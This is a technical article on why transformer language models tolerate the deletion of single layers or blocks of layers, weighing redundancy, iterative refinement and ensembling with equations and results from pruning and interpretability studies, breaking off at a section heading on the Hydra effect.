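# Why deleting transformer layers does little harm: redundancy, iterative refinement and ensembling compared

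## Deleting a transformer layer and what happens to the output

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers of the same design. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Small models have about a dozen layers and larger ones have several dozen. After training, a researcher can delete one layer and compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model. For most layers, the predictions change little, even when the model wasn't trained to work with missing layers.

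Researchers have offered three explanations for why deleting a layer does little harm. The layer may have been redundant, it may have been one step in a gradual refinement that other steps can finish, or it may have been one of many roughly independent contributions that the model adds together. The choice between these explanations matters to people who interpret these models, because they often assume that what an early layer computes will reach the output unchanged.

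### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector $h_0$. Each layer then computes an update from the stream and adds it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$, and $f_l(h_l)$ is the update, meaning the output of the attention part plus the output of the MLP part. (Attention also draws on the streams at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) In many models the MLP part takes the stream after the attention part has added to it. In others both parts take the same input, as in the equations that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Applying the equation $L$ times, for a model with $L$ layers numbered from 0, shows that the final stream is a sum:

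$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)$$

The terms of this sum depend on one another, since each layer computes its update from everything that earlier layers have added.

Before each part, most current models normalise a copy of the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; a simpler variant, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. Both then apply a learned scaling. The stream itself carries on unnormalised. One more normalisation comes just before the output, where a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, converts the stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary:

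$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$$

A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is normalised, an update's influence depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. The same vector has roughly half the influence when the rest of the stream has twice the norm.

### What deletion changes

To delete layer $s$ is to set its update to zero, so that $h_{s+1} = h_s$, and to run all the later layers as usual without retraining. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) and *TELL-TALE* (2025), a paper on removing layers to suit particular tasks, both define the operation this way. If $\bar h_l$ stands for the stream in the altered model, the final stream differs from the original by

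$$\bar h_L - h_L = -f_s(h_s) + \sum_{l=s+1}^{L-1}\left[f_l(\bar h_l) - f_l(h_l)\right]$$

The first term is the missing update. The sum after it is the response of the later layers, whose updates may change because they now receive a different input. Most of the disagreement over why deletion does so little harm is about the relative size and direction of these two quantities.

Deleting a layer does much more harm in a network without the additive structure. In a plain network each layer replaces its input, $h_{l+1} = g_l(h_l)$, and the next layer is trained only on the output of $g_l$. Without $g_l$ it receives $h_l$ instead, whose coordinates may mean something else entirely, and the error carries through every later layer. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) report that deleting any one layer reduced a plain image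 classifier to chance but barely affected a residual one. They attribute the difference to the number of paths from input to output. A plain network has only one path, which any deletion breaks, whereas a residual network also has paths around the missing layer.

The same reasoning applies to transformers. Every layer after the first was trained on sums of earlier updates, and removing one update leaves the sum close to what the layer received in training, as long as that update was a small part of it.

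### Measuring the damage

Three measures of the change recur in the literature. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the altered model's most probable token is the same as the original's. KL divergence compares the two whole distributions. If the original gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ and the altered model gives it $q(v)$, then

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

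which is zero only when the distributions are identical. Perplexity compares the altered model with real text instead of with the original model. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log q$ over the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better.

KL divergence can be small when the top prediction changes and large when it doesn't. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, and a deletion swaps the first two. The top prediction changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If a deletion instead turns 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.51 and 0.49, the top prediction stays the same but the divergence is about 0.35 nats, so top-1 agreement can be high even when deletion greatly reduces the model's confidence.

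The choice of replacement value also matters. Deletion is a form of ablation, which means overwriting a component's output to see what depends on it. Deletion sets the output to zero, but researchers also use other values. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits a component's output into its mean over a reference set of inputs and the current input's deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation replaces the output with the mean, which removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) add another option, a constant chosen to keep the model's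 loss as low as possible.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If a component's output is always far from zero in some direction, later layers may rely on it as a fixed offset. Zeroing it then does damage unrelated to information about the input. Resample ablation avoids this problem but is noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from one to the next.

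This bias is a fairly minor problem for layer deletion. Deleting a layer removes the constant part of its update as well as the informative part, so if the model still performs well, a mild choice of replacement can't be the reason. A collapse in performance is harder to interpret, because losing the constant part may have caused some of the damage.

### What the experiments found

Lad and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of single-layer deletion in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using sixteen open models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. The models range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so even the largest is small by current standards. The researchers deleted each layer of each model, one at a time, and ran the altered model on a million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. In a companion test, they swapped pairs of adjacent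 layers.

Across these interventions, the models retained 72 to 95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy without fine-tuning. They are "robust" only in a relative sense, since they lost up to 28% of that accuracy. But this loss is small for a model missing a whole layer, and much smaller than in a plain network, where accuracy falls to chance.

The damage depends heavily on where the layer sits. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, deleting one of the last few did clear harm, and deleting one from the middle did the least. Lad and colleagues saw much the same pattern on three standard language-understanding benchmarks (HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA), so the pattern does not depend on scoring next-token predictions over raw text.

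The proviso about small terms fails at the first layer. The stream entering that layer holds only the embedding of a single token, and the first update can change most of what the rest of the model receives. Lad and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units of meaning, a stage they call detokenization. In their account, the middle layers build features of the text, later layers turn those features into candidate predictions, and the final layers suppress what is irrelevant and settle the output distribution. These four stages are a hypothesis, and their boundaries are approximate.

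An earlier, smaller experiment found the same result for the first layer but not for the last ones. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn with the identity and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer, including the final ones, raised perplexity by an amount they describe as nearly imperceptible. They knew of no previous attempt to repeat the image-network result in transformers.

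Pythia 6.9B is also one of Lad and colleagues' sixteen models, so architecture alone doesn't explain the difference. The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain it either. If the intact model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens, the average rise in cross-entropy would equal the average KL divergence, and a good language model comes fairly close to that. The difference may be partly due to the scale of the plot, because the first layer's loss is so large that a moderate rise at the last layer is easy to miss. In any case, the evidence that the last layers are sensitive is weaker than the evidence for the first.

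*TELL-TALE* reports that removing selected layers can preserve or even improve accuracy on a particular task. The same deletion could still make the model slightly worse on general text, because a layer can help with most of what a model does and yet lower its accuracy on one benchmark.

### Reading a prediction from the middle of the model

Deletion shows how much the output depends on a layer. To see how a prediction develops from layer to layer, researchers use the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate stream:

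$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The logit lens decodes the hidden state before layer $l$ directly into a prediction. This amounts to deleting every layer from $l$ onwards at once, so the objection to using zero as a replacement value applies here too. In GPT-2, the predictions approach the final answer more or less steadily with depth. The method works badly in other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token.

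Their remedy is the tuned lens, which first passes the stream through a learned affine map, with a separate matrix $A_l$ and offset $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only the map, to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final one. The offset approximates the average contribution of the layers that the lens skips. The matrix accounts for the different ways that layers may represent the same feature. The lens's predictions have much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens, and they tend to converge smoothly on the final output.

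### Three explanations

On the redundancy explanation, the model did not need the deleted update. The update $f_s(h_s)$ may have been negligible next to the residual stream, so that the layer nearly copied its input to its output. Both the missing update and the later layers' response are then small. Alternatively, another layer may supply the same information, and one copy is enough. The deleted update can then be large, but no later layer has to change what it does because the other copy was already there.

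In the iterative refinement account, the deleted layer did useful work. The stream holds a running estimate of the next token, or of the features that determine it, and each layer's update moves that estimate closer to its final form. After a deletion, later layers receive a less finished estimate. Because they compute their updates from the stream, they make a larger or different correction that does some of the missing work. This correction partly offsets the change that the deletion caused, and the literature calls it self-repair, or simply repair.

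On the ensembling explanation, the deleted layer also contributed usefully to the output, but later layers don't compensate for its loss. The layers contribute more or less independently, and the sum of their contributions determines the output. Later updates hardly depend on layer $s$, so the response term is close to zero and the stream loses $f_s(h_s)$ in full. The prediction stays the same because the remaining terms still favour the same token. If this explanation is right, the damage should grow smoothly as more layers are deleted.

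In one model, different explanations can be true of different layers, or of the same layer on different inputs. Top-1 agreement after deleting a single layer cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict high agreement.

Some of the similarity in the stream from one layer to the next follows from addition alone, so it doesn't settle whether layers are redundant, though people often take it as a sign that they are. For example, if 32 updates have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, no two have anything in common, but the sum of the first 31 and the sum of all 32 still have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{31/32}$, or about 0.98.

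Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, turn this observation into a baseline. Their measure, effective depth, summarises how similar the streams at different layers are, from 1 when they are all the same to the number of layers $L$ when they are unrelated. The baseline is its value when the layers' updates are uncorrelated, $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 however deep the model is. Fifteen of sixteen language models fell below this baseline, most by 20 to 44%. Gahtan and colleagues trace most of the shortfall to correlation between the updates of different layers, and warn against reading it as evidence that the models leave their depth unused. We would expect correlated updates if layers duplicated each other's work, but also if they kept pushing an estimate in the same direction.

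The literature mixes the three explanations, and Lad and colleagues use all of them. They describe features in the middle layers as iteratively refined, and call the next stage "prediction ensembling". They attribute robustness to many pathways that contribute to the same output. They also present this ensembling as support for observed self-repair, but self-repair requires later layers to respond to a deletion, and independent contributions would not respond. Finally, they suggest that GPT-2's attention heads are more redundant than Pythia's because GPT-2 has more layers in which to refine its output gradually, which makes redundancy a by-product of refinement.

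Other authors also blur the distinctions between these explanations. Veit and colleagues, who proposed the ensemble reading, ask whether the paths through a network "exhibit a degree of redundancy". Belrose and colleagues put their deletion experiment in an appendix on iterative inference, where they take the robustness of image networks as strong support for the idea that adjacent layers encode similar representations. McGrath and colleagues, however, distinguish a spare copy from a change in later layers when they write of "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations".

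### The persistence claim

Stated more exactly, the assumption about early layers is that a representation found in an early layer is still present, unchanged and in use at the output. This persistence claim is attractive because every update appears as a separate term in the equation for the final stream, and no layer overwrites the stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, argues that the additive structure "ensures that information can persist across many layers".

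Adding each layer's output to the residual stream allows information to persist, but it also allows a later layer to cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the stream in five of the seven open models examined. Information that survives may also change form. The tuned lens needs a different map for each layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that the stream's statistics differ more the farther apart two layers are.

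## Redundancy: layers that change little or repeat other layers

A layer can be redundant in two ways. Its update may be negligible, because it is small or because it points in a direction that hardly affects the output. Alternatively, other layers may duplicate the update. Deleting several layers should have different effects in the two cases.

### Deleting several layers at once

Suppose ten layers each make an update whose norm is 1% of the residual stream's. Deleting all ten removes a vector with at most about 10% of the stream's norm, or about 3% if the updates are at right angles. If negligible updates explain the robustness, damage should start near zero and build up gradually as more layers are deleted.

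If layers duplicate each other, deleting them should do little harm until too few copies remain, and then cause a sudden loss. Suppose two layers each write one unit of some feature, and a later layer needs at least one unit to detect it. Deleting either layer does no harm, but deleting both removes the feature. This depends on the threshold. If the later layer responded in proportion to the amount of the feature present, deleting one copy would halve its response, and neither copy would be redundant.

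If $\Delta(S)$ is the rise in loss after deleting the set of layers $S$, duplication between layers $a$ and $b$ implies that

$$\Delta(\{a,b\}) > \Delta(\{a\}) + \Delta(\{b\})$$

If deleting several layers together does more harm than the sum of the harms from deleting each alone, that is weak evidence that the layers duplicate each other. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that the effects of deleting layers generally aren't additive, because each deletion changes the input to the layers that remain.

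The absence of the extra loss is more informative, and the same paper has relevant data, though collected for another purpose. The paper compared several ways of choosing layers to delete. A "one-shot" method deletes each layer alone, measures the damage, and then removes the least damaging layers together. If those layers were mostly pairs of duplicates, this method would fail badly, because it would rate both members of a pair as harmless and delete both. A greedy method, which scores the layers again after each deletion, would keep the remaining copy.

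On LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two methods did almost equally well. The intact model had a perplexity of 8.4 on C4, a collection of web text. After seven deletions, perplexity was 16.7 with the one-shot method and 16.6 with the greedy one. After nine, it was 22.7 and 21.7. The gap was wider on Qwen3 8B, where nine deletions gave 29.5 with the one-shot method and 24.0 with the greedy one. These results suggest that duplicate pairs are not the main reason layers are removable, at least in the Llama model. Many layers could still share the same content, since a greedy search could leave several copies in place.

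Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, tested joint deletion in three transformers that reconstruct camera positions and 3D shapes from images. Deleting two separate runs of layers, each from a part of the model that tolerated deletion, did about as much damage as the sum of deleting each run alone, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the estimated and measured damage. If one run had held a spare copy of what the other computed, deleting both should have done more damage than the sum. Additive damage is equally consistent with layers that change little and layers that contribute independently.

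### How the stream outgrows the updates

Many transformers have small updates in their deeper layers, relative to the stream, and the usual explanation starts with the way the stream accumulates. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Let each layer add an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths then add in expectation, so after $l$ layers

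$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h_l\|^2\right] = l$$

and the stream's norm is about $\sqrt{l}$. The next update, still of length 1, has half the stream's norm after four layers and one eighth of it after 64. To keep the same influence, a layer at depth $l$ would have to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{l}$.

In trained models, updates do get larger with depth, but not always enough to match the growth of the residual stream. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tracked variance during training and found that the stream's variance grew substantially from layer to layer, while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs grew only moderately.

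Sun, Song and colleagues named this problem the curse of depth in a 2025 paper. They attribute it to pre-layer normalisation, the usual arrangement, in which each part normalises only its own copy of the stream. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument as being that the variance can grow exponentially with depth, and that the derivative of a deep layer's output with respect to its input then approaches the identity matrix.

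The reason is visible in the formula for RMSNorm, which multiplies the stream by $\sqrt{d}/\|h\|$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. If we treat a layer as one function $F_l$ of the normalised stream, and leave out the learned scaling, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h_l\|}\,F_l'\left(I - \frac{h_l h_l^\top}{\|h_l\|^2}\right)$$

As $\|h_l\|$ grows, the term after $I$ shrinks, unless the layer becomes more sensitive at the same rate.

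A derivative close to the identity shows only that a layer's update hardly changes when its input changes, not that the layer is redundant. A layer that added the same large vector to every input would have a derivative of exactly the identity, and deleting it could still do harm. The ensembling explanation also requires updates to depend weakly on their input, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that computations in the second half of the layers depend little on each other. To support redundancy, the updates must be small compared with the stream.

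If growth of the stream were the whole problem, limiting it should make the deep layers more useful. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, but other groups have reported discouraging results. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the method concentrated computation in earlier layers and did not make better use of later ones. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. Extra depth therefore still lowered the loss in models far deeper than most of those in deletion experiments, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that late layers learn nothing useful.

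### Gradient fan-in

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, look for the cause in training. A model learns from gradients, which show how the loss would change if each quantity in the network changed slightly. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream $h_l$, and let $J_k$ be the derivative of the update $f_k$. Because each layer adds to the stream, the gradient is also a sum:

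$$g_l = g_L + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} J_k^\top g_{k+1}$$

The term $g_L$ comes directly from the output along the residual stream, while each of the other terms has passed through one of the later layers. Early layers therefore receive a gradient with more terms than late layers do. Ahmad and colleagues call the number of terms the gradient fan-in. They propose that late layers end up less useful because their learning signal is less varied, and that their small gradients are only a symptom.

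Their evidence comes from models they trained from scratch, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters. In a 16-layer transformer, the larger a layer's share of the total gradient during training, the more perplexity tended to rise when they deleted it (a rank correlation of 0.62). When they rescaled the gradients to give every layer the same norm, the late layers became even less important. They also made an 8-layer model run its last four layers two, three, three and five times, respectively. This raised the fan-in of those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20, and they became more important than the first four.

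The repetition experiment has a confound, because a repeated layer also acts several times in the forward pass. If deleting the layer removes every repetition, it removes more computation than deleting an unrepeated layer, so the damage should rise regardless of any change in the gradients. The count of terms also ignores their size. If later layers have derivatives $J_k$ close to zero, as the curse of depth implies, the additional terms contribute almost nothing. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

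Both accounts predict that late layers are the easiest to remove, but Zhang and colleagues found a larger removable region among the early layers than among the late ones in the image models they studied. A separate image encoder complicates this counterexample because it feeds the stack they deleted layers from, so even the early layers receive heavily processed input. Still, the result shows that a layer's depth within a stack isn't enough to predict whether a model can lose it.

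### Measuring how much a layer changes the stream

People who want smaller and faster models need a cheap way to find removable layers, and most methods compare the stream before and after a layer. Men, Xu and colleagues introduced a measure called Block Influence in *ShortGPT* (2024). It is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output:

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

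A layer that leaves the direction of the residual stream unchanged has a Block Influence of zero, and *ShortGPT* treats the layers with the lowest values as the most redundant.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, compare streams that are $n$ layers apart, because they want to remove a whole block of consecutive layers. Their measure is the angular distance

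$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

which they compute at the last token of each text sample and average over many samples. They use the last token because it is the only one whose stream depends on the whole text.

An update perpendicular to the stream with a tenth of its norm gives a cosine similarity of 0.995, so the Block Influence is 0.005 and the angular distance is about 0.03. An update that points along the stream scores zero on both measures, however long it is, but it still has some effect because a longer stream reduces the relative size of every later update. Both measures also treat all directions alike, although a small change in a direction the unembedding is sensitive to can alter the prediction more than a large change in another direction.

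Gromov and colleagues expect deletion to succeed where the stream changes slowly, because the layer after the deleted ones then receives nearly the input it had before. They note that if the final stream were a sum of many independent terms, removing a few would also make little difference. They reject this as the reason deletion works, because each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input, so a mismatch should normally be very damaging.

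### Removing blocks of layers

To remove $n$ layers, Gromov and colleagues find the block of $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance between its input and output. They delete that block and connect its input directly to the layer after it. They can then "heal" the model by briefly training a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, with the model's original weights compressed to 4 bits. They tested seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, all now several generations old, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers.

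On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as the deleted block grew, and then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The collapse came at different points in different families:

| Models | Share of layers removed before accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen | about 20% |

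Healing preserved only a little more accuracy and moved the collapse to slightly larger blocks. The pattern was similar on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage of text.

Healing mattered much more for next-token prediction. Without it, the loss on C4 rose to the level of random guessing at roughly the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Healed models kept a loss close to the intact model's. Their loss rose slowly, in proportion to the number of layers removed, with no jump where the question-answering scores fell. For Llama 2 70B, this slow rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone.

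Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which removes the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, accuracy dropped quickly and the loss rose sharply even when few layers were removed, but with healing the rule nearly matched selection by angular distance. They take this as strong evidence that the extra training repairs the mismatch where the layers were removed, rather than teaching the model new knowledge.

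Even so, a healed model can't show that the deleted updates were unnecessary in the original one, because healing changes the remaining layers, which may learn to do some of the missing work. The unhealed results are better evidence for redundancy, and their MMLU curve also has a flat part. But multiple-choice accuracy can hide gradual damage, because the model only has to give the right letter a higher score than the three others. The healed loss has no such threshold, and it rose steadily with the number of layers removed. We would expect a small, steady increase per layer if each update contributed a little, but not if the layers did nothing.

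### Knowledge questions and mathematics

Since deletion raised the loss without lowering MMLU scores, Gromov and colleagues looked for tasks that would show the damage. They considered whether the deep layers matter for reasoning but not for stored knowledge, or whether they matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers, because small errors could accumulate.

They tested Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Performance on both fell as soon as they removed any layers. On a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of layer removals. They take this as initial evidence for the reasoning hypothesis, since writing many tokens did not by itself make accuracy fall.

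The comparison is weaker than it looks. The intact model scored only about 43% on the written-reasoning version of MMLU, against about 69% on the ordinary one, so the written reasoning may have contributed little to its answers. HellaSwag also tests common sense and requires no long calculation. Evaluators usually score it, like next-token prediction, by the probability the model gives to whole continuations, whereas on MMLU the model picks a single letter. Part of the contrast may therefore come from how finely each test measures the model's probabilities. This doesn't explain the result on GSM8K, where the model has to produce the correct number.

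Kim and colleagues found damage on common-sense tests in newer models too. They deleted seven of the 32 layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B without healing and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and BoolQ. Their best choice of layers to delete lowered the average from 75.9% to 62.5%, and BoolQ accuracy fell from 83.0% to 73.7%. On BoolQ, Llama 2 had tolerated losing twice that share of its layers. Gromov and colleagues had suggested that small models with more training may have fewer spare parameters. That would fit this difference, though neither paper tests the idea.

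### Attention parts and MLP parts

Deleting a whole layer removes an attention part and an MLP part together, but one may matter more than the other. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests removing each part separately. Dropping half the attention parts of LLaMA-3-70B made the model 43.4% faster and reduced its performance by only 1.8%. Dropping MLP parts severely damaged performance because the models became much worse at telling tokens apart.

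He et al. attribute the redundancy of attention to three limits on how much it can change the residual stream. Attention patterns are sparse, so each position draws on few others. The vectors at different positions have become similar, so mixing them changes little. Attention outputs are also small. The measurements in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* are consistent with this, since the variance of the MLP outputs grew faster with depth than that of the attention outputs.

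All three are causes of negligible updates, and He and colleagues found the same redundancy in randomly initialised models. An untrained model has no performance to lose, and its layers have not learned anything they could repeat, so redundancy there can only mean that the attention parts barely change the residual stream. This is the clearest evidence for redundancy in the negligible-update sense, but it applies to attention parts and not to whole layers.

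### Similar streams do not imply redundant layers

Block Influence and angular distance are both used to infer redundancy from the similarity of the residual stream at different depths. The main objection is that adding each layer's output to the stream is enough to make it similar across depths. Gahtan and colleagues make this objection precise with their measure of effective depth.

They compare two layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). This is a similarity score between 0 and 1 for two sets of vectors that a model produces from the same inputs, and it ignores differences of rotation and overall scale. If $c_{ij}$ is the CKA between the streams after $i$ and after $j$ layers, the effective depth comes to

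$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}}$$

The sum runs over every pair of layers, so more similarity between streams means a lower effective depth.

Now suppose that the updates have nothing in common. Each has the same covariance matrix across inputs, and no two are correlated. The stream after $i$ layers is the sum of the first $i$ updates, and the stream after $j$ layers contains that same sum plus $j - i$ further updates. The CKA between them works out as $i/j$. The denominator of the effective depth then simplifies:

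$$1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{j=2}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\frac{i}{j} = 1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{j=2}^{L}\frac{j-1}{2} = \frac{L+1}{2}$$

and so

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

For a model with 32 layers, the denominator is 16.5, so the effective depth is 32/16.5, or about 1.94. By construction, no layer repeats any other, so this number doesn't mean that the model uses only two layers.

Only the distance from this baseline can tell us anything about a particular model. Gahtan and colleagues measured it for sixteen models, using 10,000 passages of educational web text:

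| Models | Layers | Effective depth | Below the baseline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (five models) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% |
| OLMo-2 (three models) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.5 (five models) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 18% above it |

Gemma's result seems to come from unusually long vectors at the first token position. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length, Gemma fell below the baseline like the other models.

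To find the cause of the gap, they built more baselines, each preserving some property of the real model. Neither matching the sizes of the updates nor including the initial embedding closed the gap in any of the sixteen models. Matching the correlations between updates more than closed it, and the real streams were more varied than that baseline predicted.

Correlated updates don't necessarily mean that layers duplicate what other layers have learned, because most of the similarity is present before training. The same researchers also measured models with random weights. Llama 3.1 8B had an effective depth of 4.6% of its layers after training and 3.5% before it, so training had made its streams less alike. The difference was in the same direction but smaller in the larger OLMo-2 models, and it was reversed in the Qwen3.5 models. Across all nine pairs of trained and untrained models, the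 two percentages were never more than 1.8 points apart.

Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low effective depth as unused depth, and they also separate their measure from the question of which layers a model can lose. An effective depth of 3 to 5% of the layers is compatible with pruning studies that remove a quarter to a half of them, because the measure describes the variety of the streams, while pruning tests how much damage a task tolerates. Other work uses "effective depth" for different quantities. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), for instance, combines cosine similarity with the logit lens and does report that models underuse their depth, though it describes its metrics as somewhat unstable.

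Despite this objection, similarity can still help in choosing which layers to delete. In one of the image models, Zhang and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the damage from deleting a run of layers and the cosine similarity across it. But a good ranking of layers by damage doesn't show that the lowest-ranked ones do nothing. Zhang and colleagues also recovered much of the lost accuracy by replacing the missing layers with a linear map fitted on 100 scenes, without further training the model. If a linear map can replace a run of layers, their combined effect was simple, but not necessarily absent.

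### Removable layers depend on the test

So far, layers have been called redundant according to a particular measure on particular data. Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure and data affects which layers seem removable. They deleted seven or nine layers from each of three 8-billion-parameter models (LLaMA 3, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3). They chose the layers either by minimising perplexity on C4 or by scoring how strongly the model favoured the correct answers to common-sense questions, and they ran seven search algorithms with each criterion.

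The two criteria picked different layers. Perplexity favoured a continuous run in the middle and later part of the model, while the question-based score spread the deletions more widely. The consequences for general text could be extreme. The worst case was Qwen3 8B with nine layers removed by the one-shot method:

| Qwen3 8B | Average perplexity on three text collections | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
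|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Nine layers chosen by perplexity | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Nine layers chosen by common-sense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The two pruned models score almost the same on the benchmark questions, where guessing would give about 38%, but one has almost completely lost the ability to predict ordinary text. The benchmarks alone would make the two sets of layers look equally redundant.

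The study changed the objective and the data together, so their effects can't be separated, and it used a single random seed. Changing the criterion affected benchmark accuracy no more than changing the search algorithm did. The study's strongest result is the difference in perplexity, of one to three orders of magnitude.

The algorithms often selected different layers to remove even when they used the same criterion. On Qwen3 8B, with perplexity as the criterion, the seven algorithms each selected nine layers. Together they selected 22 different layers, and no layer appeared in all seven selections. Some selections were much worse than others, but several very different ones led to similar perplexity. If the model had contained a fixed set of nine idle layers, the better algorithms should have selected them. Their different selections suggest that removing any of several sets of layers does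 similar harm. That harm is substantial, since even the best selection raised the average perplexity from 15.6 to 27.6.

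## Repair: later layers that compensate for a deletion

Deleting a layer can also do little harm because later layers compensate for the loss, even if the deleted update was large and had no duplicate elsewhere in the model. Similarity measures such as Block Influence can't detect this compensation because they are computed on the intact model, where nothing has been deleted.

### Separating the loss from the response

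To compare the missing update, $-f_s(h_s)$, with the later layers' response in one unit, researchers usually convert both into logits. Let $w$ be the column of the unembedding for one token, with the learned scaling included, and let $\sigma$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream in the intact run. The direct effect of layer $l$ on that token's logit is

$$a_l = \frac{f_l(h_l)\cdot w}{\sigma}$$

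This leaves out any influence that passes through later layers. Deleting layer $s$ then changes the logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = -a_s + \sum_{l=s+1}^{L-1}\Delta a_l + N$$

Here $\Delta a_l$ is the change in a later layer's direct effect, measured with the original $\sigma$, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation dividing by a different number after the deletion.

Suppose a deletion lowers the logit by 0.1. The layer may have contributed 0.1 with no response from later layers, or it may have contributed 2.0, of which later layers restored 1.9. The deletion score is the same in both cases. Later layers can also add to the harm if their own computations depend on the missing update. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure the direct effects of the later layers before and after the deletion.

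### The Hydra effect

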